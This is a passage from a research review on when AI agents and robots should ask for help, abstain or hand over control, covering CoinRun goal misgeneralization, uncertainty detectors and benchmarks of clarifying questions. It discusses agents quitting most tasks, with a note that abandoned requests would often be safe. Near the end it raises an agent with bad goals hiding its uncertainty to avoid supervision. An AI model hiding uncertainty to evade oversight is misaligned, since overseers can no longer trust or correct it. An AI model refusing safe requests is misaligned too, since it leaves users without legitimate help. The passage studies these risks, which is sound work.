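However, this calculation assumes that every request is equally burdensome. At 20 decisions a second, 10,000 steps take just over eight minutes, and no supervisor could answer 585 requests carefully in that time. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) therefore recommends reporting how often a robot needs intervention alongside its success rate. It also recommends describing the detector and the calibration data, because the results depend heavily on the threshold.

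### An agent that is confident in the wrong goal

An agent may fail to ask for help because it is confidently pursuing the wrong goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Di Langosco and colleagues describe agents that keep their skills in a new environment but use them for the wrong purpose. In the video game CoinRun, for example, the agent must reach a coin, which is always at the far right of the level during training. When the experimenters move the coin elsewhere, the agent still jumps over obstacles and avoids monsters, but it runs past the coin to the right-hand wall.

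*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether asking for help would solve this problem. The helper was a second agent trained on levels with the coin in random places. At each step, the first agent either chose its own action or asked the helper for one. Five rules for when to ask used the first agent's action probabilities, such as asking when their entropy was high or when the most likely action had a low probability. These probabilities come from a single policy, so they do not separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty.

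The agent collected more coins with each of the five rules than it did alone, even when it rarely asked for help. But it asked mostly at the far wall, after it had passed the coin, and seldom when it reached the coin. Its overall uncertainty did not reveal the change either, since a threshold that would make it ask on 20% of steps in the training levels made it ask on about 20% in the new levels too.

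In the training levels, "reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand wall" led to the same rewards, so the data could not distinguish between them. An agent that kept both hypotheses would become uncertain on seeing a coin in the middle of a level, because the two hypotheses imply different actions there. The trained agent had learned only to reach the wall. Its action probabilities measured how sure it was of its next move towards the wall, and it could be very sure of jumping over the coin. An ENN would help only if some of its index values produced actions that led to the coin.

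Trinh and colleagues also tried Deep SVDD, a method that trains a network to map familiar inputs close to one point and treats distance from that point as a sign of unfamiliarity. It worked better than the action probabilities when applied to the agent's internal features, but only slightly better when applied to the image. They suggest this is because the coin covers too few pixels to stand out. Asking for help at random, with a fixed probability at each step, beat all the rules based on action probabilities and did about as well as Deep SVDD.

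Trinh and colleagues trained two asking policies directly on the new levels to see how much better a rule could be. Both did far better than random asking. The policy given the image asked on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The policy given only the agent's features asked on 6.1% of steps with the coin and 13.4% without it, mostly near ledges. They conclude that the agent's features do not represent the coin, an example of feature collapse, which would also limit an epinet that took only those features.

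Plaut also describes a follow-up by Czempin and colleagues (2026), in which the helper kept control for the rest of the level after the first request. The two best rules were to ask when the most likely action had a low probability and to ask with a fixed probability at each step. An ensemble and Deep SVDD did no better than handing over randomly chosen levels from the start.

Asking with a fixed probability works because the chance of having asked grows with time. If the agent asks with probability 1% at each step, it has a 39% chance of having asked by step 50 and a 99% chance by step 500. So it finishes many easy levels alone but almost always gets help when it is stuck at the wall. Plaut points out that this works only because reaching the wall does no harm in CoinRun. If the wall killed the agent, many of the requests would come too late.

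Random asking also did well in a broader test. Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, compared 23 methods in 19 environments, including grid worlds, video games and a simulated robot arm. They penalized the agent for each step under the expert's control, with penalties ranging from zero to the expert's average reward per step. No method came first in more than 3 environments, and random asking beat more sophisticated methods in several. None of the methods used an ensemble or an epinet.

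The agents in this test could not practise with the expert before deployment, so Danesh and colleagues set the thresholds by training a weaker copy of the agent on fewer tasks and having the full agent act as the expert in the training environment. These thresholds were usually about as good as those chosen in the test environment. Replacing the threshold rules with a neural network trained in the test environment gave much better results in 10 of the 19 environments. This suggests that the main limitation was using a single threshold on a single score, rather than the threshold's value.

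### Detecting a jump in uncertainty

*RE-MOVE* (2023), by Chakraborty, Weerakoon and colleagues, presents a navigation method in which a robot asks a person for directions when its epistemic uncertainty rises suddenly. The robot measures this uncertainty at each step as mutual information, calculated from an ensemble or from dropout, and uses a Bayesian test for change to detect a significant rise in the scores. A language model then converts the person's reply into a series of movements.

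They chose mutual information because the entropy of the action probabilities can be high even in a familiar place, such as a junction with several good routes. But mutual information depended strongly on what the robot could observe. In a grid world, an agent was trained on maps without obstacles and then tested on maps with them. When the agent saw the complete map, its uncertainty was high from the start and briefly fell near an obstacle, the opposite of what the method needs. When the agent saw only its surroundings, its uncertainty stayed low until it came close to an obstacle. In a version with images, uncertainty rose by a factor of 10 to 50 at that point.

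The team also tested a wheeled robot in three rooms. In the second room, a cloth hung over a long table. The robot could pass through the cloth, but its laser scanner detected it as a solid obstacle. In the third room, the robot could reach the goal only by going under a covered table. The results table gives success rates for RE-MOVE and for a standard obstacle-avoidance planner.

| Room | Standard planner | RE-MOVE without help | RE-MOVE with help |
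|---|---|---|---|
| Clear routes | 100% | 40% | 100% |
| Clear routes and a covered table | 100% | 30% | 90% |
| Only a route under a covered table | 0% | 10% | 80% |

Help made a large difference in all three rooms, but the planner needed none in the first two. In the second room, RE-MOVE's paths were 13.5% shorter than the planner's, but RE-MOVE failed more often. The experiment did not include a robot that asked at random or at fixed intervals, so it is better evidence for the value of a person's directions than for the value of the uncertainty test. Given the CoinRun results, a comparison with such a robot would be important.

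A robot can also reduce the burden on people by asking for the least demanding kind of help first. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) describes a robot that can ask a question first, and asks someone to take over its arm only when its policy cannot produce a movement that suits the task. On a task with a cup, its intervention rate was 0.06, compared with 0.10 when a person watched and stepped in as needed, and 0.16 when the robot asked whenever the members of an ensemble disagreed. The measure counts a question as a single step of intervention, which favours a method that asks questions.

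### When the helper does better

Vision-language-action policies control robots from camera images and written instructions. *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies* (Keller, Bloße and colleagues, 2026) tested whether uncertainty scores could identify when such a policy should hand over to a stronger one. The tests used SmolVLA, a small policy, on simulated household tasks.

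Their own estimators, called kernel-variance heads, compare the policy's features z for a new situation with its features Z for training demonstrations. The score is the variance of a Gaussian process:

$$u(z)=1-k(z,Z)\,(K+\lambda I)^{-1}\,k(Z,z)$$

Here k measures similarity on a scale from 0 to 1, K contains the similarities between the demonstrations, and λ is a small constant. With one demonstration and λ close to 0, the score is about 1 − k². It is almost 0 for an identical situation, 0.75 at a similarity of 0.5, and 1 for a completely different situation. The heads have no epistemic index, so they are not ENNs. Keller and colleagues compared the heads with disagreement scores from an ensemble of two policies, which is an ENN in the broad sense, but did not test an epinet.

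In the first test, the weaker policy initially trained on only three of the ten tasks. It later trained on randomly chosen demonstrations too, and its success rate rose from 24% to about 50%, while the stronger policy succeeded about 80% of the time. Keller and colleagues ranked situations by uncertainty and measured how much success improved when the stronger policy took over the most uncertain ones. On their scale, 0 is equivalent to handing over at random and 1 to using a perfect ranking made in hindsight.

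| Ranking | All situations | Within each task |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel variance, decoder features | 0.51 | 0.11 |
| Kernel variance, vision-language features | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Ensemble, main disagreement score | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| Number of demonstrations per task | 0.52 | 0 |

The last row uses no uncertainty estimate, only the number of demonstrations for each task. It did as well as any score, so the high values in the first column mainly reflect which tasks the policy had practised. The scores are still useful to a robot that meets a new task and has no such count. But none of them helped much to identify the difficult situations within a task, partly because the same starting situation often led to success on one attempt and failure on another.

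For the second test, the team changed the camera images, instructions or other inputs within each task. Only the stronger policy had trained on these types of change. The table gives both policies' success rates.

| Change | Weaker policy | Stronger policy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 79% |
| Wrist camera blacked out | 0% | 50% |
| Instruction strongly reworded | 13% | 58% |
| Objects named by synonyms | 27% | 68% |
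| Average over all changes | 58% | 71% |

The rankings within tasks were now much better. The decoder head scored 0.46, and the other head and the ensemble each scored 0.40. Handing over helped most when an input was unfamiliar to the weaker policy and made it fail, but the stronger policy could handle it. It helped little when the camera was moved, which reduced the success of both policies by similar amounts. When something blocked the camera's view of the target object, the stronger policy did 9 percentage points worse than the weaker one.

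Keller and colleagues conclude that a change can be unfamiliar to a robot without harming its performance. Mild image noise raised the unfamiliarity score from a head that used the wrist camera but did not reduce success. Some changes that the decoder head detected almost perfectly reduced success by less than 20 points, while some that it detected only moderately well reduced it by about 40. A robot that asked for help in order of unfamiliarity would therefore sometimes ask about a less harmful change before a more harmful one.

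The heads were also faster than the ensemble because they needed only one policy. Scoring 500 situations on a graphics processor took 0.8 minutes with the vision-language head, 8.9 with the decoder head and 38.8 with the ensemble. However, the stronger policy was a program that started each task from the beginning, so the results do not show whether a person could take over halfway through. It had also trained on the changes used in the test, but a real helper may be as unprepared for a new problem as the robot.

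Asking a weak helper for help can make an agent perform worse. *When in Doubt, Plan It Out* (Gavenski, Monteiro and colleagues, 2026) combines a trained policy with a small language model in a frozen-lake grid world. Its method, PACT, estimates epistemic uncertainty with dropout and consults the language model when uncertainty exceeds a threshold set on held-out maps. An earlier method, ASK, also consults the language model when uncertainty is high, but asks for one action at a time. The table gives the average reward, where 1 is perfect.

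| Method | Small map | Small slippery map | Large map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 0.93 | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| Language model alone | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| ASK | 0.89 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| PACT | 0.98 | 0.93 | 1.00 |

ASK scored slightly lower when it consulted the language model than when it never did, which is unsurprising since the language model alone did much worse than the policy. PACT does better because the language model proposes a whole plan, which the program simulates and rejects if it is unsafe. The simulation relies on a handwritten description of how the environment works, which many robots lack. PACT also looks for plans when uncertainty is low, so its results do not show how much the uncertainty threshold contributed.

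### Language-model agents that ask or stop

A language-model agent often needs help because the user has left something out. According to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, an agent should ask only if the expected information is worth the interruption, and it should choose the question whose answer matters most to its decision. Suppose a user writes "send the report to Alice", and the address book contains two Alices. The agent should ask which one the user means, even if it is less certain about which of ten fonts the user prefers.

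Current agents seldom choose their questions this well. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that use a computer on behalf of simulated users. On tasks that involved finding information, only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 asked a clarifying question more than 5% of the time, at rates of 23.0% and 11.8%. The agents asked 609 questions in total:

| What the question concerned | Share |
|---|---|
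| Something the user had left out | 24% |
| Something the user had already stated | 53% |
| Nothing the user required | 23% |

About 9% of the simulated users' answers conflicted with the task. Runs with such an answer scored 0.14 on average, compared with 0.29 for the other runs in which an agent asked. Across runs of the same task, asking had no consistent benefit, as four models scored higher when they asked and five scored lower.

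Training can improve the questions an agent asks. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) gives agents programming and database tasks, each with three to five pieces of missing information. The agent discovers the gaps only as it works, and each one needs a separate question. Training used a reward that combined the share of gaps the agent asked about with the share of its questions that were useful. Both shares and the number of tasks completed increased.

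When nobody is available to answer, an agent can abstain. *EARS* (2026) cites earlier benchmark results in which even strong reasoning models often answered when they should have abstained. It also argues that an agent working for another agent should explain why it abstained, so that the other agent can decide what to do next. Similarly, if a robot reports only that its uncertainty is high, its supervisor has to work out whether the camera is broken or the corridor is flooded.

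*Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested whether instructions alone could make agents stop. It gave 12 language models 144 simulated tasks with tools such as bank accounts, medical records and door locks. In one task, a user asked the agent to give Alice Smith access for a delivery, but it was unclear which person the user meant. The agents could quit, and their instructions required it if they could not rule out harm or needed more information. Another language model rated the agents' safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3.

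| Model | Tasks it quit | Safety before and after | Helpfulness before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 72% | 1.01 → 2.22 | 1.05 → 1.03 |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 0.89 → 1.87 | 1.16 → 0.85 |
| GPT-5 | 12% | 1.78 → 2.11 | 1.96 → 1.91 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8% | 0.33 → 0.40 | 0.76 → 0.85 |

Across all 12 models, safety rose by 0.40 on average and helpfulness fell by only 0.03. Telling the agents that they could quit, without explaining when, raised safety by only 0.17. The agents judged the risk from the text, so they didn't need an epistemic score.

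The loss of helpfulness was probably small because of the choice of tasks. Every task left out something important, and the simulator was designed to make the agents fail. If only 1% of ordinary requests were dangerous, most of the requests that such an agent abandoned would be safe. Plaut, who helped to run the study, also notes that it did not test telling agents to be careful without giving them the option to quit, so the improvement may come partly from the mention of safety.

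### The case for caution

Plaut argues that agents should learn to recognise unfamiliar situations and act cautiously in them, because training cannot prepare them for everything. His example is a robot that learned to make coffee on a clear table and then finds a vase in the way. Nothing in its training shows whether breaking the vase is good, bad or irrelevant. More varied training would help with vases but not with every other object the robot might meet, and the world also changes after training. Having people supervise every action becomes impractical as the number of agents grows, and a person may react too slowly. Plaut therefore proposes that the agent request supervision in unfamiliar situations, and do nothing or follow a safe fallback policy until help arrives.

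A theoretical argument supports asking over trial and error. Suppose an agent has to choose between two unfamiliar actions, one of which leads to high rewards forever and the other to none. It cannot find out which is which without risking a permanent mistake. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2025), Plaut, Zhu and Russell give the agent a mentor, whom it can ask what to do in its current situation. The agent tries to maximise the probability of avoiding catastrophe over all its steps:

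$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu(x_t,y_t)$$

Here μ(x, y) is the probability that action y in situation x causes no catastrophe. These probabilities multiply across steps, so if each step is 99.9% safe, the agent has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps without a catastrophe.

Plaut and his colleagues prove that an agent can come close to its mentor's performance while asking for help on a smaller and smaller share of steps. They mainly assume local generalization, meaning that an action that is safe in one situation is probably also safe in similar ones. The agent asks when its situation is unlike any in which it has already received advice. Liaw and Plaut (2026) later study an agent that has no mentor but can abstain for a reward of zero. It cautiously tries its learned policy in situations close to familiar ones. The guarantee requires rewards to change gradually as situations become less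 familiar.

Both results also assume the agent can measure similarity correctly, which existing networks often cannot do. In CoinRun, moving the coin changes only a few pixels, but it changes what the agent should do. A measure based on pixels would treat the two situations as similar, so the agent would not ask for help.

One objection is that an agent with bad goals might hide its uncertainty to avoid supervision. Plaut agrees that this is likely, and presents his approach as a way to train agents, not to catch misaligned ones after deployment. If the agent is uncertain about its true objective, it has a reason to ask. The CoinRun agent hid nothing, but it had no such uncertainty because training had left it with only one goal.

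Another objection is that too many agents may need help from too few people. Plaut replies that nobody should deploy agents in high-stakes settings without at least partial supervision, but accepts that commercial pressure may lead companies to do so anyway. In that case, the agent needs a safe action it can take without help. A delivery robot can usually stop in a corridor and wait, but a car on a motorway would have to detect the problem early enough to leave the road.
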